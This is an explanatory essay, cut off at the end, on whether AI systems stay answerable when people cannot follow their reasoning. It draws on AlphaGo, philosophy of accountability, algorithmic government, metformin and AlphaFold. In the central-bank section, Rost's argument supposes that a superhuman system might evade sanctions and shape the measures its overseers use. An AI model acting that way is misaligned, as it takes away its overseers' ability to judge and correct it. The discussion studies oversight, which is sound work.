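# Answerability when AI reasoning exceeds human comprehension

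## What it means to answer for a decision, and how AI reasoning can escape its audience

To be answerable for a decision is to be open to a legitimate demand to give one's reasons for it and let others judge them. Patients make this demand of doctors, courts of officials, and mathematicians of anyone who claims a theorem. Meeting it requires someone who has the reasons and someone else who can follow them. Artificial intelligence (AI) puts both in doubt, because some systems now reach correct conclusions in ways that neither their users nor their makers can retrace. Philosophers treat this as a problem of responsibility, while AI researchers mostly treat it as a problem of oversight, meaning how people can judge, correct or stop a system more capable than they are. The best-known early case comes from a board game, where the stakes were low and the record is unusually complete.

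### Move 37 and game 4

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of Go in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. AlphaGo won the first game. On move 37 of the second, on 10 March, it played a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an enemy stone, on the side nearer the centre. Shoulder hits are common against stones close to the edge, but this one was on the fifth line, where conventional teaching held that the move gives the opponent too much safe territory along the side. *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go* (Snell, 2016) quotes Cade Metz, who reported for Wired that the program was leaving a group of its stones in the lower half of the board to play elsewhere, and that the commentators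 could not begin to evaluate the move. After the match, Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in 10,000.

Michael Redmond, a professional of the highest rank, called the move creative and unique, and An Younggil, another professional, called it rare and intriguing. The commentators could name the type of move and the convention it broke, but they could not say whether it was good. By the middle of the game they could not say who was ahead either, although AlphaGo's own estimate already favoured AlphaGo. Lee took unusually long to reply. Fan Hui, the European champion, had lost 5–0 to an earlier version and then advised the DeepMind team. The move puzzled him for about ten seconds, and then he saw how it connected with the stones already on the board. AlphaGo won after 211 moves. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo*, the company's page on the project, calls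 the move pivotal. But An thought Lee's answer exquisite and saw control of the game change hands several times before the endgame, so the win alone does not prove that the move was good.

We know how the program's machinery arrived at it. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes two kinds of neural network, programs whose behaviour depends on very many numbers adjusted during training. A policy network takes in a board position and gives each legal move a probability. It was first trained on some 30 million positions from games between strong human players, so its probabilities approximate what such a player would do. Games against other versions of itself then produced a stronger network. A value network takes in a position and predicts who will win. Together, the networks guide a tree search, which simulates possible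 continuations. The policy network keeps the search from spreading over every legal move, and the value network lets it evaluate a line without following it to the end of the game.

In each simulation, the search moves down the tree by choosing the move *a* with the largest *Q(a) + u(a)* at each position. *Q(a)* is the average result of earlier simulations that passed through *a*. *u(a)* is a bonus proportional to *P(a) / (1 + N(a))*, where *P(a)* is the policy network's probability for the move and *N(a)* is the number of times the search has tried it. When a simulation reaches a new position, the program averages the value network's prediction with the result of a very fast playout to the end of the game, and passes this average back up the tree. When time is up, it plays the move that the simulations visited most. The bonus first steers the search toward moves that humans would make, then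 shrinks as the search tries them more often. A move with a human probability of 1 in 10,000 gets almost no bonus, and Bailey infers in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?*, a post on a personal blog, that the move's simulation results must have been very good to compensate.

AlphaGo was designed to maximise its probability of winning, regardless of the margin. It would choose a line with a 99 percent chance of winning by a point and a half over one with an 80 percent chance of winning by 20 points. Human players use the margin as a rough guide to how well they are doing, so a program that gives points away for safety looks careless to them. Late in the same game, move 167 struck commentators as a blatant mistake, but An wondered afterwards whether it was better described as a declaration of victory.

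Three days later AlphaGo again played moves that made no sense to the people watching, but this time the moves were bad. At move 78 of game 4, Lee placed a white stone in the middle of Black's position, a move Google gives the same 1 in 10,000 probability as AlphaGo's earlier one. AlphaGo replied with a mistake at move 79 but still estimated its chance of winning at about 70 percent. The estimate collapsed only at move 87, after which AlphaGo played a run of very bad moves and eventually resigned. The Verge's *Go champion Lee Se-dol strikes back to beat Google's DeepMind AI* (2016) reports that commentators wondered whether they were seeing errors or another of the week's strange strategies that would eventually work. They had reason to wonder, because the first three games had taught them that their own sense of a bad move was a poor guide.

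The errors have a fairly plain explanation. David Ormerod, who analysed the match for the website Go Game Guru, suspected at the time that the search had discarded Lee's line as not worth following, a risk in any search that saves effort by ignoring improbable moves. About the later blunders, SmartGo's *Wishful thinking*, a post by a maker of Go software, points out that moves such as 87 and 161 were threats that any competent opponent refutes. The search also simulates games in which the opponent fails to answer the threat. Once every sound continuation is losing, those simulated oversights can lead the search to choose a move that works only if Lee does not notice the threat. The same procedure produced moves 37 and 87, and to spectators both looked like moves that no strong player would make.

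Game 5 shows that access to a program's internal data helps people judge its play, but only to a degree. AlphaGo let a group of its stones die early on, and Redmond, in Google's *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), a day-by-day log of the match, compares the play with the mistake in game 4. Fan disagrees in *Challenge Match*, a commentary written with access to the program's data. Fan argues that AlphaGo had not gone wrong as it had in game 4, because its estimate of its chances had barely moved, and that the dead stones later proved useful. But Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, said that the program had made a bad mistake early in game 5. A steady estimate is also weaker evidence than Fan suggests, because in game 4 the estimate was 70 percent just after the decisive mistake.

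### Answerability and accountability

Nobody owed the commentators in Seoul an explanation, but a patient, a prisoner or a refused borrower is in a different position, which philosophers writing on answerability have tried to describe. T. M. Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from judgment-sensitive attitudes: beliefs, intentions and other states that a rational person takes up or drops according to the reasons she sees. It makes sense to ask a person to justify a belief, but not a headache. Angela Smith, in "Responsibility for Attitudes" (2005) and later papers, builds a general account of responsibility on this idea, in which being responsible for something just is being open, in principle, to a request to justify it. David Shoemaker replies in "Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability" (2011) that this conflates different kinds of responsibility. A parent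 may go on loving a child who has done terrible things and have no reason to offer for it, yet the love still belongs to her and reflects on her. For Shoemaker, answerability concerns a person's judgment in particular, her capacity to say why she took one course over another.

All three write about people, whose reasons are their own. They also don't specify who asks for those reasons, and the study of government has a more useful model for that. "Analysing and Assessing Accountability" (2007), by Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor owes an account, such as a court, a regulator, a patient or a scientific community. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. For example, a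 surgeon whose patient has died tells a review board what she did and why. The board asks whether she had considered another procedure, judges whether her decision was sound, and may restrict her practice.

Answerability is the part of accountability in which someone gives reasons for a decision and a forum questions and judges them. Some parts of accountability require the forum to understand more than others. A board can suspend a surgeon because too many of her patients die, even if it understands none of her explanation. But to ask her a good follow-up question, it must have understood her first answer.

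Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, applies this idea to AI. He begins with two conditions for responsibility that go back to Aristotle: the agent must have had control over the act and known what they were doing. Most calls for explainable AI rest on the second condition, because a person who uses a system blindly does not quite know what they are doing. Coeckelbergh adds a justification based on the people a decision affects, whom he calls responsibility patients. They may demand reasons for the decision, and whoever uses AI to make it must be able to provide those reasons. This changes what counts as an adequate explanation, because one that satisfies an engineer meets the knowledge condition but may still be useless to a person who was refused a loan.

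### Grounds, causes and reasons for relying

The question "Why did it play there?" has at least three kinds of answer, and much of the dispute over AI and accountability comes from confusing them.

Some answers explain what caused a decision without justifying it. After the second game, David Silver, who led the research on AlphaGo, went back through the program's calculations in the control room. A record of those calculations can include every multiplication and explain how the program came to place the stone where it did, but it doesn't show why the move was good. The same is true of people. A sleepless night may cause a judge to give a harsh sentence, but no appeal court would accept it as a justification.

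Grounds are the considerations that support a conclusion. For example, Fan explains the strength of White's fortieth move in game 5 by saying that it loosely joined White's groups on the left and right, restricted what Black could build along the top and began to enclose the centre. A Go player can dispute each of these claims. But Fan worked them out himself from the board, so he may be right about why the move was strong and still wrong about what in the networks led to it. An explanation that has to report the considerations that actually produced the output must meet a stricter standard than one that only has to be sound Go analysis.

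Elsewhere Fan offers no grounds. For one early fight, he reports that AlphaGo preferred a continuation that nearly every published commentary contradicts, warns that this will come as a shock, and cites nothing beyond the program's preference. About a narrow lead near the end, he remarks that AlphaGo's analysis of endgames is trustworthy, so White can be confident. That is a reason for relying, a reason to accept a conclusion because of where it came from or how somebody checked it. Such reasons can be excellent, and most people have no other kind for believing that a bridge will hold. But they would support any other move the same program might have made equally well, so a questioner cannot learn from them what favoured this one.

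The causes of a decision, the reasons for relying on it, and the good grounds for it differ most clearly when a forum has to deal with error. Suppose Lee had asked on 13 March why AlphaGo played move 79. The causes were all recorded, and there were strong reasons for relying on the program, which had just beaten him three times. But there were no good grounds for the move, because it was bad.

### Four ways for grounds to escape people

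Writers on AI often call a system a "black box" when nobody can give its reasons. The term covers at least four different problems, which need different solutions.

Sometimes the process is hidden because a company keeps its system secret, and disclosure can fix that. DeepMind let Fan see the data, so he could look into a question about game 5 that the live commentators could only argue over. Neural networks are also hidden in another way, because their owners can print out every number but the numbers have no labels. The audience in Seoul would have learned nothing from them, even with more time. A tool that translates the numbers into considerations people recognise might help, but whether such tools can be made reliable is an empirical question.

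An argument can also be too long for a person to check, even when every step is open to inspection. DeepMind's researchers reported that AlphaGo searched about 60,000 positions a second, or 3.6 million a minute, each an ordinary Go position that a professional could assess. A more extreme case is the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) puts the proof at about 17 million lines of computer code. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take one person some sixteen years of eight-hour days. More time or more readers would solve this in principle, but in practice people need a shorter version, if one exists. Some conclusions may rest on many small considerations that no summary can convey with full force, and nobody can know beforehand which conclusions those are.

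Other arguments depend on concepts that nobody has yet. Rereading them doesn't help, but a teacher may. The evidence from Go is moderately encouraging. Fan says that White's fortieth move in game 5 went beyond what he and other players had imagined, and that they all agreed it was right once they had seen it. His world ranking rose from 633 to around 300 in the months after he first played AlphaGo. One player's ranking is weak evidence, however, and Go suits this sort of learning because the student can keep playing and find out who wins. No result in Go helps settle whether humans could learn every concept a machine might use. If they could not learn some of them, this is the only one of the four problems that neither time nor help could ever remove.

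Lastly, decisions may come too fast for people to intervene. Coeckelbergh gives the examples of automated missile defence, software that counters cyberattacks, and high-frequency trading, where a person who had to approve each step would always be late. Each decision can still be understandable, and an investigator with a good log could review it the following week. Most forums ask for reasons after the fact anyway, so speed need not prevent them from getting an explanation, but a later review comes too late to prevent harm. The volume of decisions adds to the problem, because a forum can examine one trade out of a million, but somebody has to choose which one.

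Real systems tend to combine these obstacles. Move 37 came from networks whose internal features had no labels and a search too long to read, and it contradicted what players then believed about the fifth line. Only speed was not a problem, since Lee had minutes to think about the move. The combination matters because fixing one obstacle can leave the others in place. For example, a log of every simulation would have made AlphaGo's search fully transparent, but it would also have given people several million more positions to read.

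### Who could be asked

In Seoul, Aja Huang, a DeepMind team member and amateur Go player, placed the black stone on the board for AlphaGo. Nobody would have thought to ask him to justify the move. In other settings it is less obvious whom to ask, and there are three main candidates.

One candidate to answer for a decision is the system itself. AlphaGo could produce moves and probabilities, but nothing resembling an explanation. Present-day language models produce explanations on request, so it is natural to question them, but it remains unclear whether their explanations have much to do with how they reached their conclusions. Coeckelbergh rules out the system as a responsible agent because it has neither free will nor awareness of what it is doing. He acknowledges that he assumes this in order to get on with the rest of his argument. The assumption only bars a machine from bearing blame,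 and the machine might still give reasons that a forum can test.

The user, meaning the doctor, bank or official who acts on the output, made a decision in the ordinary sense by choosing to rely on it. A user can normally give reasons for that choice, but those reasons don't answer a patient's question about what in her scan points to a tumour.

Developers chose the training data and the objective, and they can answer for both. DeepMind's engineers could explain exactly why AlphaGo gave up points for safety. They could not explain particular moves, and one of them said the team had no idea what the program would come up with. A system also rarely has a single developer. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Coeckelbergh lists those who might be responsible: the software's developers, the car's manufacturer, Uber, the person using the car, the pedestrian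 and the state that regulated the trial. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. Coeckelbergh adds "many things", since a faulty sensor made by one firm can feed bad data to sound software written by another. Some of the parties also have an interest in playing down their own part.

There are four competing views on what happens to accountability when none of these candidates can give grounds that the forum can follow. The most pessimistic is that accountability fails, because an account that nobody can assess is not an account at all. A more hopeful view is that reasons for relying on the system can be enough, whether they come from its track record or from an independent check of its output. Others expect AI systems to explain their reasoning in terms that weaker overseers can judge. Still others would set aside the system's reasons and require the people who chose to rely on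 it to answer for that choice.

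## The view that accountability fails when no one can follow the reasons

On the most pessimistic of the four views, a forum that receives an explanation nobody can understand has received no account at all, even if the records are complete and the people who hand them over are honest. This goes further than calling the explanation unsatisfactory, which few people would dispute.

1. An actor who is accountable for a decision owes a forum an account of it, including the reasons for it.
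2. To count as an account, what the forum receives must let it judge whether those reasons are good.
3. A forum cannot judge reasons that it cannot follow.
4. Therefore, if the forum cannot follow the reasons, it has not received an account.

Premise 1 is close to Bovens's definition of accountability, and premise 3 is hard to deny as long as "follow" means understanding the reasons well enough to see whether they support the decision. The argument depends mainly on premise 2. Someone could accept the other premises but reply that a forum can do its job by judging something else, such as how often the actor has been right. A defender of premise 2 could point to a hospital review board that receives two reports on the same death, one sound and the other fluent nonsense, and cannot tell them apart. Whatever the board then decides, the reasons in the reports have contributed nothing to its decision.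 But the board might still be able to hold the surgeon to account on other evidence, so a pessimist has to show that this evidence fails too.

### Three checks on a central bank

In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argues that accountability fails when no one can follow the reasons of an AI system with public authority. Rost uses "cognitive comparability" to mean a rough parity of cognitive architecture between those who govern and those they govern. Political theories rely on this parity but seldom mention it, because every government so far has consisted of humans. For example, a theory that requires governments to justify their power with reasons citizens can accept assumes that citizens can follow those reasons.

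Rost's main example is the central bank. Parliaments hand monetary policy to independent experts because politicians are always tempted to boost the economy now and leave the inflation for later. Three checks keep the experts accountable. The bank publishes minutes and holds press conferences, which gives the public some transparency. Its leaders must testify before the legislature, which makes them answerable. Politicians can also sanction the bank by appointing new leaders.

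One of these checks can be weak while the others hold. If the minutes are uninformative, a committee can still question the governor. If the governor is evasive, politicians can still see that inflation has missed its target and appoint someone else. Rost argues that the checks stay separate only because the overseers know enough to use each one. Legislators, with help from staff economists, can tell whether the bank has met its target and whether the testimony makes sense.

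Rost then imagines giving a limited public role, such as monitoring compliance with a treaty, to an artificial system that far exceeds any human institution. The constitution restricts the system's mandate, humans can suspend or dissolve the system, and its authority lapses unless they renew it. Rost also assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, so the problems would arise even if it were not hostile. Publishing its internal workings would help only as far as researchers could interpret them, which current methods allow only in part. Its testimony would be useless to a legislature that could not evaluate it. There would be no governor to replace, and a system so much more capable than its overseers might find a way around any other sanction. All three checks weaken at once because each depends on overseers who can assess the system's performance for themselves.

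Part of this result is true by definition, because Rost calls a gap in capability "radical" when it degrades the mechanisms that work for institutions like central banks. Rost does answer a related objection, that a superhuman system was bound to fail tests drawn from democratic theory, by pointing out that human institutions get mixed results on the same tests. Central banks largely pass on accountability, while the use of a secret risk score in American criminal sentencing partly fails on legitimacy. This shows that the tests can distinguish between human institutions, but the definition is still circular.

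The more substantial claim is that the checks fail together. That is plausible for transparency and testimony, since both depend on people understanding the reasons they are given, but less obvious for sanctions. A legislature could switch off a system because its results were bad, just as a review board can suspend a surgeon on the basis of her patients' death rate alone. So Rost must also assume that people can no longer judge the results, and offers two arguments for this. A system that intervenes on a large scale changes the conditions against which anyone would measure its success. And a system that models its overseers well can anticipate and shape the measures they use. To find out whether a measure still reflects what people care about, the overseers might then need the abilities they lack. These arguments have some force for a system that exceeds its overseers in every relevant respect,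 but little for a program that reads scans for signs of cancer, because later tests will usually show whether it was right.

Rost also distinguishes two reasons people might not understand a system. They may lack the tools to interpret it, which Rost calls opacity and treats as an engineering problem. Or they may have full access to its reasoning and still be unable to follow it, which Rost calls incomprehensibility. A judge's 200-page opinion is neither, because a diligent reader can read and follow it. Rost expects a superhuman system to be incomprehensible, arguing that it would lose its advantage if it had to reason in ways people can follow. But a system can outperform people without thinking in ways they cannot. AlphaGo's search was far too long for anyone to read, but a professional could have assessed any single position in it.

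Rost's conclusion about accountability is less pessimistic than the argument above. Rost lists the failure of accountability as "contingent", meaning that better technology might repair it, but adds that the label may understate how deep the joint failure of the three checks goes.

### Power that people cannot contest

Rost's system does not exist yet, but political philosophers have made a similar argument about software that governments already use. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, defines "algocracy" as a system of government in which algorithms organise the data behind decisions and so limit what the people involved can do. He worries that nobody will understand the decisions even if officials hide nothing, whereas most critics of such systems worry about secret data collection. He argues that public decision-making is legitimate only if people can take part in it and understand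 it, and that growing reliance on algorithms threatens its legitimacy by limiting both.

Danaher models his argument on David Estlund's case against epistocracy, or rule by those who know best. Estlund holds that even if an elite makes better decisions, its authority over other people needs a justification that those people can understand and could accept. Danaher thinks the same is true of an algorithm that makes better decisions. He illustrates the problem with Amazon's warehouses, where software puts each item wherever there is space and workers rely on it to plot a route to the goods. Everyone understands that the purpose is efficiency, but no worker could keep track of where everything is. This may be harmless for storing books, but Danaher fears that public decisions will also come to depend on systems people can't follow.

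Danaher argues that to coerce people while respecting them as equals, a state must let them examine the factors that make its systems work, although not in every detail. Telling citizens what a system is for, such as picking out the people most likely to be evading tax, is not enough. He also has little faith in human review, which European data-protection law has long required for some automated decisions. A reviewer cannot review what she cannot interpret, and if only specialists can interpret it, everyone else has to trust them. Still, Danaher weighs the loss of comprehension against benefits such as better tax collection and perhaps less biased decisions, so he does not claim that an incomprehensible procedure has no legitimacy at all.

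*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues, against Danaher, that opacity makes government illegitimate only when it leads to violations of what the public is owed. The paper also doubts that algorithmic decision-makers have such obligations in the relevant sense. The officials who use the algorithms certainly do, so this doubt matters less than it may seem to. But to answer the objection to Danaher, a pessimist has to say which of people's rights opacity violates.

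Vredenburgh (2021), in *The Right to Explanation*, bases her argument on people's interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which combines having a say in the rules, planning one's life around them, and challenging mistakes or unfairness. The interest is strongest where people cannot avoid an institution and have little power within it. In 2009, for example, Washington, D.C. introduced a model for evaluating teachers and used the results to help decide whom to fire. Because the model was complex and proprietary, fired teachers could find nobody to explain why they had lost their jobs. They could not contest the evaluations effectively or tell their former colleagues what to do differently.

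In *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, Lazar (2022) argues that officials owe explanations mainly to the political community, because it authorises them to use power and must be able to tell whether they use it properly. He imagines a town that appoints 1,000 litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. When a stranger orders you to pick up litter, neither of you can establish that she has any right to do so. Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give her authority. On his view, the public's ability to check power is part of what makes the power legitimate.

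This is the best support that premise 2 receives from political philosophy, but the example does not fully support it. The constable lacks proof of her appointment. If she had a badge and a baffling reason for her order, many people would still think that she had authority. To show that her reasons matter too, Lazar needs another comparison, with a person who bases every decision on a horoscope and happens to do well. Someone who made the same choices and understood why they were right would be more self-determining. Lazar thinks that a community that follows recommendations it can't understand is likewise less self-determining. This is persuasive, but it shows only that such a community governs itself less, while premise 2 requires a complete failure.

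### A correct refusal

Suppose a city gives emergency payments to the tenants most likely to lose their homes, and a model ranks the applicants using hundreds of items from their records. The city turns down a cleaner who is behind on her rent. The official who signs the letter can tell her what the payments are for, which records the model used and that her score fell below the line. No one can explain why it was low. Suppose also that the model is right, and she will keep her flat without the money.

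Some of what she loses comes from not knowing that the model is right. A tenant the model had misjudged would get the same letter. If she appeals, she can't point to an error and can only ask the city to look again. Something similar happened in Indiana when the state tried automating welfare eligibility decisions. Vredenburgh cites a state senator's complaint that people received denials for "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which document or signature was missing. These losses matter because systems make mistakes, and the losses would shrink if everyone knew that the system made very few.

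Other losses would remain even if the model were perfect. The cleaner is thinking of giving up a shift to look after her mother, and she has no way of knowing whether that would change the answer next winter. She also cannot object to the criteria. Suppose her score was low because relatives have lent her money before, which does make eviction less likely. She might say that the city should not penalise people whose families have helped them, and other voters might agree with her. The model's accuracy does not answer this objection, which is about how the city should use the prediction, and she cannot raise it until somebody knows that the loans counted against her.

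Telling someone what would have changed a decision about them helps, but it isn't always enough. Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, considers a bank that refuses a mortgage because the applicant has no long-term loan history. The applicant now knows what to change, but she doesn't know whether the bank treats a loan history as a sign of responsible borrowing or uses it because it correlates with wealth, which is arguably less fair. To judge whether the refusal was fair, she needs the reason the loan history counted. Taylor doubts that it makes sense to ask an automated system for such a reason, and the bank may keep its own reasons secret.

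Taylor therefore accepts much of the pessimist's diagnosis but recommends judging automated systems by their outcomes. In the cleaner's city, an audit might show that some group of tenants was being left out of the payments. The public could act on that finding, but the cleaner would learn nothing from the audit about her own case.

The losses are smaller in medicine. Most patients would choose a treatment that doctors can't explain over one they can if it worked better. Lazar agrees, but points out that trials can measure how well a treatment works, that patients usually have good reason to trust their doctors, and that both want the patient to recover. These conditions often fail when a government uses an algorithm to decide who gets help. The cleaner wants to stay in her flat, while the city wants to limit its spending. If the city never pays the tenants it turns down, it also won't learn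 how they would have fared with the money.

### How much a forum has to follow

Forums have never understood everything put before them. Juries judge surgeons without having medical training, and doctors follow recommendations that have good evidence behind them but no good explanation. Human officials, too, may not know exactly why they decided as they did. Lazar replies that an institution can explain a decision without analysing anyone's private motives, by saying which procedure it followed, what evidence it used and whether it treated like cases alike. He thinks institutions can already explain much of what algorithms do in the same way.

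Most of the philosophers above accept that partial understanding can be enough. Danaher asks for more than a general rationale but less than every detail. Vredenburgh thinks that a high-level description of the rules is usually enough if people also have free expert help. One of her examples is Robodebt, an Australian scheme that sent people notices of welfare debts that many did not owe. The system assumed that people earned their income evenly across the year, so it overestimated what seasonal workers had earned in the weeks when they claimed benefits. Once campaigners had publicised the method, people could correct mistakes without a detailed explanation of their own notices. Partial understanding was enough in this case, which counts against any version of premise 2 that requires complete understanding.

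To answer this reply, the pessimist has to show that people cannot follow the part of the reasoning that decides the case. In the Australian case, people could follow that part because it was simple arithmetic. The cleaner understands the purpose of the payments and the kinds of records behind her score, but neither would help her tell a good refusal from a bad one. Vredenburgh accepts that the right to explanation she defends would sometimes rule out opaque systems altogether, when the stakes are high, the decision imposes a harm or withholds an entitlement, and people have no chance to learn how to comply with the rules.

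The pessimist also has to show that nobody else can follow the reasons on the forum's behalf. Legislators do not need to understand every economic model if their staff economists do. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), which applies the idea of cognitive comparability to current AI governance, explains why this remedy might stop working. Most theories of delegation assume that overseers merely lack information and would understand it if they had it. Others assume that everyone's understanding is limited in roughly the same way, so institutions can compensate. Neither assumption holds if overseers cannot process the information they receive and the system keeps improving while their own abilities stay about the same. But this situation is only a possibility, and one team's failure to explain a system is weak evidence that no other team could.

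Lastly, the forum must be unable to tell how much it has missed. A judge who understands half of an expert's report usually knows which half, and can ask about the rest. Vredenburgh acknowledges that a simplified model of a complex algorithm can give people an illusion of understanding, and may help an institution hide unfair decisions. If the city told the cleaner that her score depended mainly on her income, she might believe it, check her payslips and give up, because she would have no reason to ask about the loans.

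## The view that a track record can stand in for reasons

A forum that cannot follow a system's reasons can often still count its mistakes. Defenders of track records therefore reject the pessimist's second premise, that an account must let the forum judge the reasons, and hold that an account can rely on observed results instead. Some philosophers of medicine call this position reliabilism. *The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper on opaque models in medicine, describes it as the assumption that accuracy matters more than explainability. The rationale is that doctors already use many treatments that nobody can fully explain, and should hold a machine-learning model to the same standards of evidence as any other medical intervention.

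### A drug whose mechanism is in dispute

Metformin is the most widely prescribed drug for type 2 diabetes. Carter points out in *The Legibility Problem* that people have taken it for over 70 years, and researchers still disagree about how it lowers blood sugar. Until the 1990s they thought it mainly made the body's tissues use more glucose. New tracing methods then drew attention to the liver, which releases glucose into the blood. One hypothesis was that metformin blocks complex I, a group of proteins that helps supply liver cells with energy. But blocking complex I takes a concentration of metformin that normal doses produce only in the intestines.

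In *Metformin inhibits mitochondrial complex I in intestinal epithelium to promote glycaemic control*, Sebo, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2026) studied the drug's action in the intestine. They bred mice whose intestinal lining contained a yeast enzyme that can replace complex I and that metformin does not block. In these mice, metformin no longer made the intestines take up extra glucose. The result is strong evidence about male mice, but the human evidence comes from blood measurements, and the question remains open. A recent review, *The Molecular Mechanisms of Metformin's Action on Blood Lipid Profile*, still attributes the drug's effect mainly to the liver and describes the mechanism there as unsettled.

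Doctors prescribed metformin without waiting for an answer, because trials and decades of use had shown them what happens to people who take it. The record also settled a question about its safety. A related drug, phenformin, had been withdrawn because it raised the risk of lactic acidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Similar fears delayed metformin's approval in the United States until 1995, according to *Navigating Metabolic Challenges in Ovarian Cancer*, a review of new uses for old drugs. A later analysis of 347 trials and cohort studies found no evidence that metformin caused more lactic acidosis than other diabetes drugs. Sebo and colleagues think both drugs lower blood sugar in the same way. If so, regulators could not have decided which of the two to keep from the mechanism alone.

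Good explanations can even do harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy for breast cancer because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would prevent the cancer from returning. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was wrong.

Carter questions how far the comparison with AI holds, because people carried out every step of metformin's development, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. But the trials would have been just as informative if a machine had suggested the drug. A more serious difference is that a drug has no reasons for what it does, so there are none that people fail to understand. When a patient asks why she should take metformin, her doctor can fully answer for the decision to prescribe it by pointing to the trials and her blood tests. The manufacturer can likewise answer to a regulator, who may question how it chose trial patients and withdraw the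 drug if the results are bad.

The model that ranked the cleaner's application for emergency payments replaced a judgment that an official would once have had to give reasons for. Its track record, like an audit, would give her no information about her own case. The record supports holding the city accountable for its use of the model, through questions, judgment and consequences, but it does not make anyone answerable for the grounds of her refusal.

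### Blind trials for protein structures

Protein structure prediction is about as favourable a case for track records as one could hope for. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and its function depends heavily on the shape it folds into. Determining one shape by experiment can take months or years, so researchers have long tried to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Since 1994, a competition called the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested their methods every two years.

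The test is blind. Laboratories tell the organisers about structures they have not yet published, and the organisers release only the sequences, so competitors cannot tune their programs to the answers. For the 2024 round, *Protein Target Highlights in CASP16* reports that 56 research groups in 15 countries offered 103 structures. Competitors typically get three weeks to send in their predictions, as *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2* explains. The organisers pick targets that are harder on average than a newly solved structure chosen at random. Independent assessors then score the predictions by standard measures.

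DeepMind entered a redesigned version of its program AlphaFold in the 2020 CASP contest for predicting protein structures. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) report a median error of 0.96 ångströms in the protein's backbone, against 2.8 for the next best method. An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. The researchers also tested the program on 3,144 chains that were published after its training data ended and had no close matches in that data. The median error was 1.46 ångströms, so the success did not depend on CASP's choice of targets.

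A biologist can't tell from a good average whether to trust a particular prediction. AlphaFold therefore gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the predicted structure around it will match an experiment. Researchers can check these scores against experimental results, as they would check a weather forecaster's percentages against the weather. On 10,795 protein chains, Jumper and colleagues found a correlation of 0.76 between confidence and accuracy, and their fitted line predicts an accuracy of about 89 for a chain with a confidence score of 90. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* describes a similar check on about 2.76 million amino acids.

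Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023) also tested the scores independently, in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, by comparing predictions with structures from crystal experiments. Where AlphaFold's confidence was above 90, the median error was 0.6 ångströms, but one amino acid in ten was off by more than 2 ångströms. Where confidence was between 70 and 80, a third were off by more than 2 ångströms, and below 70, more than three quarters were. Some of this error reflects real variation, since two crystal structures of the same protein typically differ by 0.3 ångströms. Terwilliger and colleagues recommend treating the predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirming important details by experiment.

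A biologist can therefore find out how accurate AlphaFold has been on similar proteins and how high its confidence score is for this one, but not why a particular loop should fold to the left. Jumper and colleagues tracked structures as they took shape in the network, and saw that some proteins settled early while another changed several times. These steps are part of what caused the prediction, but they give her no grounds for believing it. A low confidence score is also unexplained, since the program may lack evidence or that stretch of the protein may have no fixed shape. The version that Terwilliger and colleagues tested also did not take account of small molecules bound to the protein, so she could not use it to find out how a drug would change the structure.

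She can usually accept this because she can do the experiment herself, and a misplaced loop wrongs nobody. Assessors who know the right answers can hold AlphaFold's developers to the accuracy they claim. Few public institutions that use AI have these advantages.

### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has made *n* decisions and nobody has found a mistake. It might be perfect, or it might have been lucky. If every decision fails independently with the same probability *p*, the chance of getting through all *n* without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves reasonably open, statisticians commonly look for the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

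(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A thousand decisions without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate near 0.3 percent. If the true rate were higher than that, a record this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. The bound is not a best guess. The chance that the true rate is lower also depends on what people had reason to believe beforehand, so the record alone does not show that this chance is 95 percent. But someone who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would be about 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.3 percent.

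Showing that a system fails less than once in a million decisions requires about three million decisions without a failure. At one decision a minute, day and night, that would take nearly six years. If an expert needs a working day to check whether each decision was right, checking them all would take about 12,000 years of work. A single failure raises the requirement to about 4.7 million decisions.

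By this arithmetic, a surgeon who has done 200 operations without a death has only shown that her death rate is probably below 1.5 percent. A hospital can still be more confident in her than her record alone would justify, because it knows how she trained, can ask her how she would handle a difficult case, and has long experience of how surgeons go wrong. It has much less such knowledge about a new AI system. A forum that relies on results alone therefore needs a longer record from an AI system than it would accept from a person.

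The formula also assumes that the decisions are independent and that future cases will be like past ones. A bank learns little more from a thousand nearly identical loan applications than from one. If a thousand hospitals run copies of the same model and one copy misreads an unusual kind of scan, the others will misread it too.

### When the cases change

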